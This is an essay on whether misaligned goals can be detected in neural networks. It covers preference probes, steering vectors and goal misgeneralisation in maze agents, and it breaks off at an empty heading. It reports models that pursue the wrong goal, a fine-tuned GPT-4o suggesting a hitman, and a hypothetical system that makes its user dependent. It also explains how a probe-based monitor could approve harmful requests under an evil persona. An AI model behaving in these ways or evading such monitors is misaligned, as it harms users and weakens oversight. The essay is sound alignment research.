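Brain activity can reveal something about people's preferences even when they are not choosing. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014) recorded people's neural responses to possible options while they were not making decisions, then used those responses to predict what they would choose. The predictions extended to items and groups of people that the researchers had not used to build the model. Someone auditing an AI would similarly like to learn what it would choose before it has the opportunity.

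Brain decoding still falls well short of reading a person's values. Suppose two people compare job A, which pays well and helps others, with job B, which does neither. One cares only about money and the other only about helping. Both prefer A, and both may show the same value signal. Job C, which pays even better but harms people, would distinguish them, because the first would prefer it to A and the second would not. A scan could reveal this difference without either person taking the job, but only if somebody thought to show them job C.

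Many sets of values could fit the same ranking of known options, and the experimenter chooses those options. A person's values also include how they would trade one good against another in situations they have never considered, and which of their desires they would rather not have. The brain may contain no settled answer on these matters until the person is asked.

This approach is also circular, because researchers find the value signal by matching brain activity to preferences they have already inferred from behaviour. If someone's choices in the laboratory misrepresent what they care about, a decoder fitted to those choices will reproduce the error.

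### From an active region to a mental state

An experiment may show that a brain region becomes active when people value something, but that doesn't mean a person is valuing something whenever the region is active. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack drew attention in 2006 to how easy it is to assume otherwise. He called inferring a mental state from brain activity "reverse inference", and its reliability depends on what else activates the region.

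Take some invented figures. A region is active in 90 per cent of scans in which a person is valuing something, and in 45 per cent of the other scans, because surprise and memory also activate it. Suppose people are valuing something in 20 per cent of all scans. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a person is valuing something, given that the region is active, is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.54 ≈ 0.33.

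So the inference would be wrong two times out of three, even though the region almost always responds to value. If the region were active in only 5 per cent of the other scans, the probability would rise to 0.82. The probability also depends on how common the mental state is. For a state that occurs in one scan in a thousand, even the more selective region would give a probability of less than 2 per cent. Someone looking for a rare and dangerous goal would therefore need either an extremely selective signal or a second source of evidence.

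Decoding patterns instead of overall activity helps, because a pattern can be more specific than a region, but it doesn't remove the problem. The classifier that Haynes and colleagues trained can only output "add" or "subtract", so it would give one of those labels even to the brain activity of a person who was planning to multiply or thinking about lunch.

### When the subject does not cooperate

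All of these experiments depended on subjects cooperating. Bode and colleagues tested people beforehand and scanned only those who naturally chose left and right about equally often, waited 15 to 50 seconds between decisions and did not plan ahead. They dropped one of the twelve volunteers from the analysis for uneven choices and very long trials. In the arithmetic experiment, an uncooperative subject could have prepared to add and then subtracted, and the researchers would have trained their classifier on a false label.

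In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and their colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published a language decoder that used fMRI to recover the gist of a story a person was hearing. They had to train it on many hours of scans from that person, and it did poorly on other people. A person who had cooperated in training could still interfere with the decoder later by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story.

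An AI system can't refuse to be recorded or spoil the recording by moving, as a human volunteer can. But researchers still depend on its cooperation, much as Haynes and colleagues depended on their volunteers', if they label its activations by what it says it wants or by how it behaves when it may suspect a test. Those labels can be wrong even when the recording is complete.

### Codes that change while behaviour stays the same

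A decoder that works today may fail next month even if its subject hasn't changed its mind. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes an experiment by Driscoll and colleagues in which mice ran through a T-shaped maze after being trained until their performance was nearly perfect. Individual neurons in the posterior parietal cortex responded most strongly at particular places in the maze, and those places shifted over time. A decoder trained on one day's recordings did progressively worse on recordings from more distant days.

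Neuroscientists use the term representational drift when the neural code changes while the animal's behaviour, and presumably what it wants, stays the same. This is very different from value drift. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* lists reports of representational drift from the hippocampus and from visual, auditory, olfactory and parietal cortex. Some of the day-to-day change is noise that later reverses, but a significant part accumulates over days to weeks.

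*Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* tested whether previously unmeasured changes in behaviour caused the drift by recording the position, speed and acceleration of mice in a maze and the forces they applied to a headstage. If they had, the neural code should have changed most where behaviour changed most, but it changed at a similar rate throughout the maze. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, as its title indicates, attributes part of the effect to changes in how animals take in what is in front of them. Both papers could be right, since a mouse can look at a scene differently while running through it in the same way.

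The cause is also disputed. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes several theories in which connections between neurons keep changing after an animal has learned a task. One, by Qin and colleagues, holds that many arrangements of a neural code work equally well and that noisy learning shifts the code among them, which rotates the whole pattern but preserves its structure. But *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* proposes a mechanism that doesn't need such changes.

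Rotation alone would ruin a fixed decoder. Suppose the direction that separates "left" from "right" turns by 10 degrees a day, always the same way. The signal along the decoder's original direction shrinks with the cosine of the angle, to 87 per cent of its strength after three days, 50 per cent after six and nothing after nine. The patterns for left and right remain as far apart as they were at the start, so a decoder that researchers refit every morning would lose less than 2 per cent of the signal before the next refit.

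Builders of brain-computer interfaces, which let people with paralysis control a cursor or produce speech, deal with changing signals in roughly this way. At the start of a session, they may ask the user to attempt a known movement, such as steering towards a target on the screen, then refit the decoder to the new activity. Some systems recalibrate during ordinary use by assuming that the user was aiming all along for whatever they finally selected. The signals can change because the brain's activity drifts or because the electrodes pick up different neurons from one day to the next. *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* avoided the problem by analysing each day's recordings separately.

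Recalibration works because the builders know what the user is trying to do, and the user wants the device to work. Neither condition is guaranteed for an AI whose values may have changed. When a probe for some goal stops working on a later checkpoint, the goal may have changed, or the network may simply encode it differently. In the mouse experiments, stable behaviour suggests the second explanation, but an auditor who is worried that a model's behaviour is misleading can't rely on it to decide between the two. If the auditor refits the probe until it agrees with the model's behaviour, the probe can no longer reveal that the model's aims differ from its behaviour. It would be safer to refit the probe on simple cases where the content is known independently, and then apply it to the cases that matter.

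### Brains and networks compared

AI researchers have far better access to the networks they study than neuroscientists have to brains. A voxel in a typical fMRI scan is a few millimetres across and contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, whose activity the scanner measures indirectly and with a delay. Electrodes are more precise but reach very few cells. The monkey experiment on vacillation recorded between 96 and 196 single neurons or small groups of neurons at a time. Researchers who have an artificial network's weights can record every activation exactly.

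Researchers studying language models can also collect as many examples as they can pay for. Participants in the replication by Bode and colleagues made about 11 decisions in each five-minute run, or roughly 110 over ten runs. A language model can answer a million prompts, with no memory of the earlier ones unless somebody supplies it. This should help a great deal in avoiding the low accuracy of the brain studies, much of which may come from blurred measurements and small samples.

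The ability to intervene is an even larger difference between brains and networks. Haynes wanted to know whether a person could reverse a decision after the early signal appeared. Each human decision happens only once, and the available ways of stimulating a human brain are crude. In a network, researchers can ablate the signal or steer with it, then rerun the same input, and repeat this for thousands of inputs. They can therefore often find out whether a signal is a passing bias or controls the outcome, a question neuroscientists have argued about for decades in the case of brain signals.

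Neuroscientists have an advantage because human brains share a biology. Haynes and colleagues could map eight brains onto one anatomical template and look for intentions in the same place in each, and Smith and colleagues could predict the choices of people whose data they had not used. However, Bode and colleagues found that the informative pattern differed in every participant, and their best region was on the opposite side of the brain from the one in the original study. Even so, they knew roughly where to look. Two AI systems with different architectures have no common anatomy, so a reading from one gives little guidance about where to look in the other. Checkpoints from a single training run are easier to compare, since they are more like one person's brain on different days.

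The larger advantage of studying people is that they can label their own intentions. A volunteer who intended to add numbers knows it and can show it a few seconds later by adding them, and the experimenter knows from experience what such an intention is. People also share hunger, fear and affection, which gives researchers many ways to check a claim about what somebody wants. Researchers looking for a value that a language model learned in training have no such labels, and the model's own account of its values comes from the same training.

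Better recording doesn't solve that problem. Researchers can partly avoid it by studying small systems whose training they control, where they know which goals the training rewarded and can build situations in which those goals lead to different actions.

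## The maze agent that learned to seek the wrong thing

One such system is a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. They rewarded the mouse only for reaching the cheese. During training the cheese was always in the top right corner, so going to the corner earned as much reward as going to the cheese. When the researchers then put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

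The mouse still navigated new mazes competently, so this is goal misgeneralisation rather than a loss of skill. Langosco and colleagues define the difference by whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of some reward or by a fixed rule for which move to make in each position. In a small gridworld, they calculated a probability of more than 99 per cent that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a reward, compared with about 7 per cent for an agent that got stuck.

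The failure is easy to prevent if the developer knows which two goals to separate. In CoinRun, a related game where the coin normally sat at the right-hand end of the level, placing it at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The maze's designers knew which goals to separate because they built the maze to produce this failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea to a 2019 proposal by Evan Hubinger.

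### Channels that track the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for the goal inside one of these networks. It had 3.5 million weights and had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5×5 squares. Its behaviour was more mixed, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Three distances predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese: the distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The straight-line distance still mattered after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, although the mouse can't walk through walls.

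The network's activations are arranged in channels, each a grid that roughly matches the maze's layout. Halfway through the network, there are 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 numbers. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team's original blog post, describes how one team member looked through the channels that changed when the cheese disappeared. Channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. The team inspected channels by eye and found eleven whose values tracked the cheese's position in the maze.

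They tested these channels by overwriting them with activations from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not affect the mouse's moves. Across 200 mazes, these activations changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork 11 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent when the cheese was somewhere else. So the channels carry mostly, but not only, the cheese's location.

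The team could also redirect the mouse. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 often drew it towards the matching part of the maze, past the real cheese. To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route. On 13×13 mazes the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. The score is an average per move, not the chance of reaching the square. With a score of 0.695, the mouse has a 0.695¹⁰, or about 2.6 per cent, chance of following a ten-step direct route without a wrong move, though it might still reach the square by a longer route.

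Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. The edits also worked less well the farther the target was from the path to the top right corner.

Steering with whole patterns of activations worked when a pattern was either added or subtracted, but not both. Subtracting the difference between "cheese" and "no cheese" activations made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top right corner drew the mouse towards the corner when added, but had no effect when subtracted. An auditor who had tried only subtraction might have concluded that the corner vector had no bearing on corner-seeking.

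### A goal, or pushes on movement?

A commenter on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* asked why the team called channel 55 part of the mouse's motivation, when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. One reply was that "motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a location that depends on where the cheese is. That definition is reasonable, but it blurs the difference between a change in a system's beliefs and a change in its goals, which an auditor looking for value drift needs to tell apart.

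The evidence mostly supports the commenter. When the team copied in activations that placed the cheese far from the corner, the mouse ignored that location, so the channels can mark a place the mouse won't head for. A representation of the goal itself would have to differ between a mouse going for the cheese and one passing it by, even with the cheese in the same place, and swapping the two representations should swap the destinations. Mini and colleagues did not isolate such a representation.

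*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a 2023 post about the same network, examined layers nearer the output and found channels that seem to push for particular moves. In mazes like the training ones, when channel 73 was highly active at a fork, the mouse went right 98 per cent of the time and found the cheese that way. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went right just as often when the channel was highly active, but the cheese lay in that direction in only 33 per cent of cases and the corner in 65 per cent. Channel 121 worked similarly for "up". Setting channel 121 to zero raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found cheese in the bottom right corner from 40 to 52 per cent. The post hypothesizes that many such components each push for a move, some in response to the cheese and some to the corner, and that the stronger combined push determines where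 the mouse goes.

If so, the network may not store "go to the corner" in any single place. One can still tell a target from a push, because a push towards "up" favours up wherever the mouse is, while a target favours different moves from different squares. Channel 55 behaves like a target and channel 121 like a push, so this network seems to contain both. It remains unclear what determines whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner.

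Consistent choices don't establish what an agent's goal is either. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to seek objects such as a red cross, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then offered the agents pairs of objects and gave each object a score, using the difference between two scores to predict how often an agent would choose one over the other. The scores correctly predicted the favourite in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing. Brown and Young could also model these seemingly coherent preferences well as a sum of separate attractions to colours and shapes.

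Their model also suggests how an old value can survive new training. In a simplified version with invented numbers, training raises an object's total value to 4 and splits any increase evenly between its colour and its shape. Training on a red cross gives *red* 2 and *cross* 2. A black cross is then worth 2, so training on it adds 1 to each part, giving *cross* 3 and *black* 1. *Red* is still worth 2, so a red cross is now worth 5, and the agent prefers it to the black cross it has just learned to seek. Testing the agent only in mazes from the second stage would not reveal this preference, because they contain no red crosses.

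Brown and Young found that values from the first training stage persisted, and that shared features grew stronger, which left new ones weaker. They predict both effects from an agent's training history, without reading any activations. The evidence comes from one kind of network, with a single training run per agent, and a version of their model that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well.

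### Plans in later game-playing agents

Researchers have since learned much more from the internals of agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) fitted linear probes to the 32 activations that one layer of the network holds for each square. The probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had extra time to compute before moving.

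To check that the agent used these routes, the researchers built 200 levels with a short route and a long route. They added the probe's direction for "never step here" along the short route, and a direction pointing down the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, compared with 28 to 34 per cent with random probes. Redirecting a box was harder and succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) objects that most of these levels don't require long-term planning, and tests its own edits on hard levels.

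*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) showed that probes were not necessary. Of the 96 channels in the paper's main Sokoban network, 59 directly marked where a box or the agent would go. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. Editing the movement channels made the agent take a different move, chosen by the researchers, 88 per cent of the time. The researchers found similar channels in four other networks they trained separately. They could not interpret 21 of the main network's channels.

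This is much better than anything available for the mouse, but knowing an agent's plan is not the same as knowing its goal. The route shows where a box is going, and the researchers knew why from the rules of the game. Neither team studied an agent that had learned the wrong goal. If the mouse had a plan this legible, a route ending in an empty corner would at least show where it was headed before it moved.

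Bush and colleagues also examined 50 checkpoints from the Sokoban agent's early training. They found that the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once probes could decode its plans well. But they fitted new probes as they went, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe fitted to an early checkpoint would have kept working on later ones.

*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, is a reason for caution on that point. It extends the maze work to an agent that must collect a blue, a green and a red key and then a gem. The agent's network used the same channels for all of these objects, at different levels of activity, rather than dedicated channels for each. The general pattern held across checkpoints, but the details of individual channels drifted.

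The agent normally picked the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it pick the green key first 94 per cent of the time. Activity in the network normally rises as the agent collects keys, so the edit may have made the network respond as if the agent already had the blue key, rather than changing the agent's goal.

### Could inspection have exposed the problem first?

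To a researcher who had the mouse's network but only the training mazes, channel 121 would have looked like an almost perfect indicator that the cheese was up. The researcher would have had no reason to suspect that it also responded to the corner. The methods that found the cheese channels involved moving or removing the cheese, and anyone willing to do that could have watched where the mouse went instead of examining its network.

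There is a partial way around this. In the network that Mini and colleagues studied, the cheese moved within a 5×5 region during training, which may be enough to identify a channel that tracks it. A researcher could then edit that channel to mark a distant square and see whether the mouse went there, without showing the network an unusual maze. Judging by the later results, the mouse would have been less likely to go there the further the square was from the path to the corner, which would have been a clue to its goal. This method would fail if the cheese had always been on the same square during training.

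Reading an agent's goal from its "critic", the most obvious place to look, could have been misleading. In the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained, the critic is the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses moves. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate was highest at the wall at the end of the level, whether or not the coin was there, which might have suggested that the agent wanted to reach the wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there and kept going right.

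Knowing the candidate goals in advance helped greatly in the maze but also caused a mistake. The team expected a cheese goal and a corner goal. According to *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, they treated mazes where the mouse went to neither as exceptions and dismissed them. They realised only late in the project that the mouse's goals were "richer" than those two. An auditor without such a list would need another source of hypotheses.

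Earlier checkpoints might be one. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* suggests that the mouse may have first learned to head for the corner and later learned to seek the cheese, without entirely losing the first habit. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a similar sequence in agents in a simpler gridworld. If the mouse did the same, an early checkpoint would sometimes have walked past cheese a few squares from the corner, and a researcher could have noticed this in the ordinary training mazes.

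## A preference direction found in two language models

Researchers can have a language model choose among thousands of outcomes or tasks, whereas the mouse could only choose between corridors. They can use the model's choices to rank all the options, then look for that ranking in its activations.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) built such rankings for 23 models. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then used the answers to estimate a utility for each outcome, a number for how strongly the model favours it.

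Their statistical model treats each utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Suppose three outcomes have means of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The model should pick the top outcome over the middle one 84 per cent of the time, since Φ(1) = 0.84, and the middle one over the bottom one equally often. It should then pick the top over the bottom 98 per cent of the time, even if nobody has asked it to compare those two. If the fitted utilities predict such held-back choices well, the preferences are coherent, in the sense that one ranking accounts for them.

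In a later version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues reported that the utilities for OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted 92.0 per cent of held-back choices, compared with 50.3 per cent for a simulated chooser that answered at random. The fit was generally better for models that scored higher on a broad knowledge test. Cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, fell below 1 per cent in the largest models.

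Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from activations. The probes did little better than chance in small models but came close to the accuracy of the fitted utilities in large ones. This comparison was between separate models, not between stages of one model's training. Still, it suggests that researchers who want to fit a probe early in training and follow it may find no linear signal until the model is quite capable.

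### How far the ranking depends on the question

The best-known result was also the most alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) doubt that answers to such questions measure stable preferences. They put 180 opinion-survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o, and varied only the format, by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between the human populations of different countries. The main findings of *Utility Engineering* also did not replicate when models were allowed to answer that they were indifferent.

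The original question's wording is a problem too, because it doesn't make clear that saving one group means letting the other die. A model may therefore treat the options as two pieces of good news. When a critic reworded the question to spell out the deaths, GPT-4o's apparent exchange rate fell from about 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to about 1.4. Mazeika replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, but agreed that the models don't contain a single utility function.

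In Mazeika and colleagues' own checks, the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version correlated strongly across seven languages, rephrased questions, typing errors and different labels for the options. They also argue that a model that always picks "A", whichever outcome comes first, is expressing indifference in the only way the format allows. They averaged the choices over both orders, which turns this habit into a 50–50 preference, and the utilities then fitted the choices much better.

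Both sides can be right, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. If one wording gives three outcomes utilities of 3, 2 and 1, and another gives them 2.2, 2 and 1.8, the two sets correlate perfectly even though the gaps are 80% smaller in the second. The order of a model's preferences is therefore more trustworthy than any exchange rate. Someone looking for value drift should keep the wording fixed and worry more about a reversal in that order than about a change in the size of the gaps.

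### From choices to a direction

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, applied the same method to tasks. The model picks which of two tasks to carry out, so its choices are closer to ordinary behaviour. They studied two models with public weights, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. The 6,000 tasks came from real chat logs, general instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts designed to make values conflict.

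Gilg and colleagues estimated a utility for each task, then trained a linear probe to predict it from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. They call the probe's direction the preference vector.

On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. Squaring these correlations shows that the probe accounts for about 75 per cent of the variation in Gemma's utilities and 89 per cent in Qwen's. When the researchers trained the probe on 13 of 14 topics and tested it on the one left out, the correlations were 0.834 in Gemma and 0.872 in Qwen.

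A probe might achieve this just by recognising kinds of text. If a model prefers writing fiction to helping with fraud, any probe that can distinguish the two will predict its choices fairly well. So Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into numbers representing its content. This baseline did worse for both models, and the gap was larger on unseen topics.

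Tests that hold the task fixed and change what the model prefers give better evidence. When the prompt told the model that it adored or hated cheese, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese moved with the model's choices, at a correlation of about 0.95. In another test, the prompt contained a ten-sentence biography in which only the sentence about one interest changed. The probe ranked the task matching that interest first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

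The researchers then steered Gemma by adding the preference vector to the activations for one task's text and subtracting it from those for the other. Going from the strongest steering against a task to the strongest steering towards it raised the chance that Gemma chose it from about 1 to about 99 per cent. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The vector worked even when one task was harmful and the other harmless. Gilg and colleagues chose this range of steering strengths after seeing the results, so the size of the change is more informative than its exact endpoints.

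Steering barely worked in Qwen, although the probe was more accurate there. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, the largest swing at a similar strength was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Qwen routes each token through only some of its components, which may make a single direction less effective, but the pilot was too small to be conclusive.

When the researchers removed the direction from Gemma's activations, 98 to 99 per cent of its choices stayed the same, and removing a random direction changed more of them. Other parts of the network presumably carry enough information to make the choice. An auditor could use the direction to read or shift Gemma's preferences, but could not expect removing it to eliminate an unwanted preference.

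### The reversal under an evil persona

Language models can adopt different personas, and a chatbot's default persona is a helpful assistant. Gilg and colleagues wrote a prompt that told Gemma to be a man who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting. They took 500 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic, and supplied a prewritten answer that complied with each request. They read the preference probe at the end of each answer.

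The probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless ones on average under the default assistant, but 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. The researchers did not retrain the model or refit the probe. The text encoder's gap narrowed from −3.23 to −1.01 but did not reverse. Another persona, an AI that believes it has feelings, also narrowed the probe's gap without reversing it, so a persona prompt alone doesn't explain the reversal.

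The preference vector therefore tracks what the active persona favours, rather than harmlessness or any fixed sense of goodness. Steering in open-ended conversation supports this reading. Pushing Gemma along the vector raised a judge's average score for evil from 3.14 to 4.9 when the model played the evil persona, but left the assistant at the bottom of the scale.

This makes the probe useful for detecting drift but dangerous as a safety filter. A developer could keep the 500 pairs as a standard test and measure the gap regularly. If the gap changed sign, the developer would be warned that the model had come to favour harmful tasks, and would know which tasks were harmful without relying on the model. But if the developer noticed that harmless requests score highly under the assistant and set up a monitor to approve anything with a high score, the monitor would tend to approve harmful requests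 over harmless ones under the evil persona.

The gap reversed clearly in only one of the four settings that Gilg and colleagues examined, which was Gemma with the probe read at the answer. Even there, the reversed gap was only a quarter of the original size. In Qwen, and in Gemma when they read the probe at the end of the request, the gap shrank towards zero without crossing it. This is harder to interpret, because the model's preference may have weakened or the probe may have become less accurate.

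The assistant's probe also predicted the evil persona's wider preferences, but only weakly, with a correlation of 0.243, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, so a probe that merely repeated the assistant's preferences would have produced a negative correlation. With the number of training tasks held at 2,000, training on four personas instead of one raised the average correlation on other personas from 0.49 to 0.71, though a developer would still have to guess which personas to include.

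Prompts caused all of these shifts. When Gilg and colleagues instead fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, the old probe's predictions barely correlated with the new preferences (−0.10). A new probe reached 0.71, so the preferences were still readable, but not along the old direction. The model's general knowledge and mathematics scores stayed within about a point of the original's, so a change in values can make a fixed probe fail without any gain in capability. But a probe for an ordinary Llama model kept some of its accuracy on eleven versions fine-tuned to have different characters.

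### A direction for expected success

In reinforcement learning, "value" means the reward an agent can expect from its current state onwards. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) investigated whether Qwen3-8B, a small language model, tracks something similar, namely how likely its current approach is to succeed.

Jiang and colleagues used another model to write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. At some point the player works out the rule. The researchers took the next paragraph the player wrote, averaged Qwen's activations on the text after the rule was satisfied, and subtracted the average on the text before. For example, if the player writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I loved it", they subtract the average before the dash from the average after it. The resulting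 direction is their value axis.

The axis also works on tasks unrelated to the game. On competition mathematics problems, activations were higher on the axis when Qwen was confident of its answer, and dropped just before it abandoned an approach. Steering towards high value made Qwen backtrack less and write code with fewer comments, while steering towards low value made it backtrack more and explain itself at greater length.

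One experiment distinguishes this axis from preference. Jiang and colleagues trained each of 50 copies of Qwen to pick a particular word from a list, which raised the rate at which the copies picked their word from 27 to 88 per cent. When the word appeared in the model's own answer, the share of trials in which it scored highest on the value axis rose from 21 to 36 per cent. When it appeared in the user's list, before the model had chosen, its score hardly changed. Steering a listed word along the axis also didn't make the original model choose it more often. Steering along a different direction, found by contrasting paragraphs written after the first approval with those written before, did make the model choose the word more often, raising the rate from about 38 to 44 per cent.

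### Preference, expected success and long-term goals

A preference is a ranking of options, while expected success is an estimate of how well the current attempt will go, whatever its goal. An assistant might prefer writing a poem to formatting a spreadsheet but expect to do better on the spreadsheet.

Knowing a system's expected success also doesn't tell us what the system counts as success. Suppose one system has a 90 per cent chance of finishing an honest report, another has a 90 per cent chance of sabotaging one, and each counts success as 1 and failure as 0. Both have an expected value of 0.9, so we can't tell them apart by that number.

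A gain in capability should raise a system's expected success even if its aims stay the same. Jiang and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they fine-tuned Qwen on school mathematics problems. Its answers to new problems of that kind then scored higher on the value axis, but its answers on a benchmark it had not been trained on did not. A monitor that treated every rise in the score as value drift would raise false alarms whenever a model learned something.

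Jiang and colleagues suggest that the axis could still help auditors measure goals without relying on a model's self-reports. They propose testing whether models trained to be misaligned assign higher value to misaligned actions. The test would have to compare actions the model can perform equally well, so that a difference in value doesn't just reflect a difference in skill.

A long-term goal can call for different choices at different times. A system that aims to make its user dependent on it, for example, might choose to tutor the user one day and withhold an explanation the next. Its ranking of those tasks would change even though its goal had not, so a probe that tracked the ranking perfectly would make it look as if the goal had changed.

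Even a consistent preference may not motivate a model to do anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) estimated utilities for seven newer models that predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing. They then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, sometimes one the model ranked highly and sometimes one it ranked low.

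Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake favoured the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since plain encouragement to try hard produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time. They also wrote worse when a win would fund something clearly harmful, so they hadn't ignored the consequences.

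The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or their training may push them to do good work whatever the prize. Preferences could still guide behaviour elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues found that when they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. But the models were again only stating a choice, and didn't have to do any work for it. Zhou and Ackerman give good reason not to infer a goal from a coherent ranking alone.

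### The same probe through a capability gain

None of these experiments followed one probe while a model became much more capable. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of different sizes and fitted new probes to each. Gilg and colleagues changed a model's persona while its abilities stayed about the same. Their two main models, Gemma and Qwen, differ in architecture as well as size, so comparing them can't show how growth affects a preference vector.

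In the missing experiment, researchers would offer the same pairs of tasks to successive checkpoints of a single model as its abilities grew. They would compare the model's choices with the predictions of the original probe and of a newly fitted one. If the choices stayed the same and only the new probe predicted them, the encoding of the model's preferences would have moved. If the choices changed and the original probe predicted the change, that probe would have detected a real shift in preference. The tasks would need to be about equally easy at every checkpoint, because a model might avoid a proof it can't complete and choose it once it can, without any change in what it values.

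## Watching for misalignment during fine-tuning

Several groups have taken a well-behaved model, fine-tuned it briefly on data that made it behave badly, and tracked its activations during training for signs of the change. Such training adds little to a model's general abilities, so this is an easier case than the large gain in capability that worries Soares. But it does change what the model favours, and researchers can check their readings of the activations against the behaviour of every checkpoint.

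### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the data was code with a security flaw, and none mentioned the flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting a hitman to a user fed up with their husband. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the fine-tuning. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

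Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Training on insecure code can cause it, but the same code had no similar effect when the users in the training examples explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the assistant's apparent intent. They describe the resulting behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. It is value drift in the sense that the model favours different things, but it isn't evidence of a hidden plan.

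The results of the behavioural tests depended on how the questions were asked. Asking for answers as Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed fine when asked plainly.

Stopping training early doesn't look like a dependable remedy either. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B models trained on insecure code began to differ in misalignment from those trained on secure code after about 40 steps. Their coding had already begun to differ by then, but their performance on the coding task kept improving afterwards.

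### Persona features and persona vectors

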